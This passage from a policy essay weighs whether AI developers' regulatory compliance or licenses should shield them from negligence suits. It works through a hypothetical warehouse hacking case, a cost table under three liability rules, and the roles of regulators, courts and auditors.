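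Supporters of a complete defense can argue that a company answerable to both a regulator and a jury may not know which standard to meet. But official standards go out of date, and a developer may discover a danger long before its regulator does. The economist Steven Shavell opposed automatic protection on the related ground that an unusually dangerous firm should do more than a standard written for the average firm requires.

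The difficulty of testing AI is another reason to avoid a complete defense. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Courts can reasonably ignore a developer's compliance with its license under strict liability, but doing so in a negligence case would deprive the jury of useful information. The best rule is probably that a license's weight depends on what the regulator examined. If examiners saw all the evidence and approved the safeguard that failed, a jury should need a strong reason to find the developer negligent. The license should carry little weight if the developer hid evidence or learned of the danger after receiving it.

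### One break-in under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a hacker uses an AI model to break into the controls of a refrigerated warehouse and turns off the cooling, spoiling $10 million worth of food. The hacker is abroad, beyond the reach of the courts. The developer had met every official standard, but a week earlier its staff had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and put off fixing the flaw.

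An immediate repair would have cost an extra $300,000. If the delay created a 5% chance of a $10 million attack, the expected harm was $500,000, so the developer should have paid for the repair. The table assumes that the repair would have stopped the hacker, and it leaves out legal fees. The owner's chances of winning are also invented.

| Effect of meeting the standard | Owner's chance of winning | Who pays the $10 million? | Developer's expected cost of waiting |
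|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defense | 0% | The owner or its insurer | $0 |
| Some evidence of care | 70% | Probably the developer | $350,000 |
| No defense | 90% | Very probably the developer | $450,000 |

A complete defense gives the developer no financial reason to make the repair quickly. Under either of the other rules, waiting costs more than the repair. But if juries gave official approval so much weight that the owner's chance of winning fell to 50%, the expected cost of waiting would drop to $250,000 and the developer would save money by delaying. A strong presumption can therefore encourage delay just as a complete defense does.

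Ball's plan would put this case in the first row unless the owner could prove gross negligence, while California's new law would put it in the second row. The White House Accord does not change liability, so an auditor's report would be ordinary evidence, if the owner could get a copy.

The main weakness of combining a license with lawsuits is that developers may be less open with the regulator, because anyone who later sues them could use their reports of near misses as evidence. American aviation law has a partial solution. Courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a suit for damages, but the parties can use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI would let the regulator learn from near misses without hiding them from victims.

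### Who should do what?

Licensing is the best of these tools for preventing rare, very large harms, because the regulator can act before anyone is hurt. A safe harbor is a weak incentive here, because a company that would go bankrupt in a disaster anyway has little reason to pay for protection from full liability. Private experts can still help by designing and running tests for the regulator.

Lawsuits are better at compensating victims, as long as the developer or its insurer can pay. For larger harms, the regulator could require developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund as a condition of the license.

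Finding out what went wrong takes both licensing and lawsuits. A court case exposed the missing parentage forms at one British clinic, but only the regulator, the HFEA, could discover how common the problem was. Private auditors may see as much as a regulator, but they are less useful to the public if they report only to the company that hired them.

Lawsuits also check the regulator. A developer can seek judicial review if the regulator is too strict, but has no reason to complain if it is too lenient. An injured person does have a reason, and their suit against the developer can reveal warnings that the regulator missed or ignored. A complete defense would largely remove this check, because judges could dismiss many cases before the developer had to hand over its documents.
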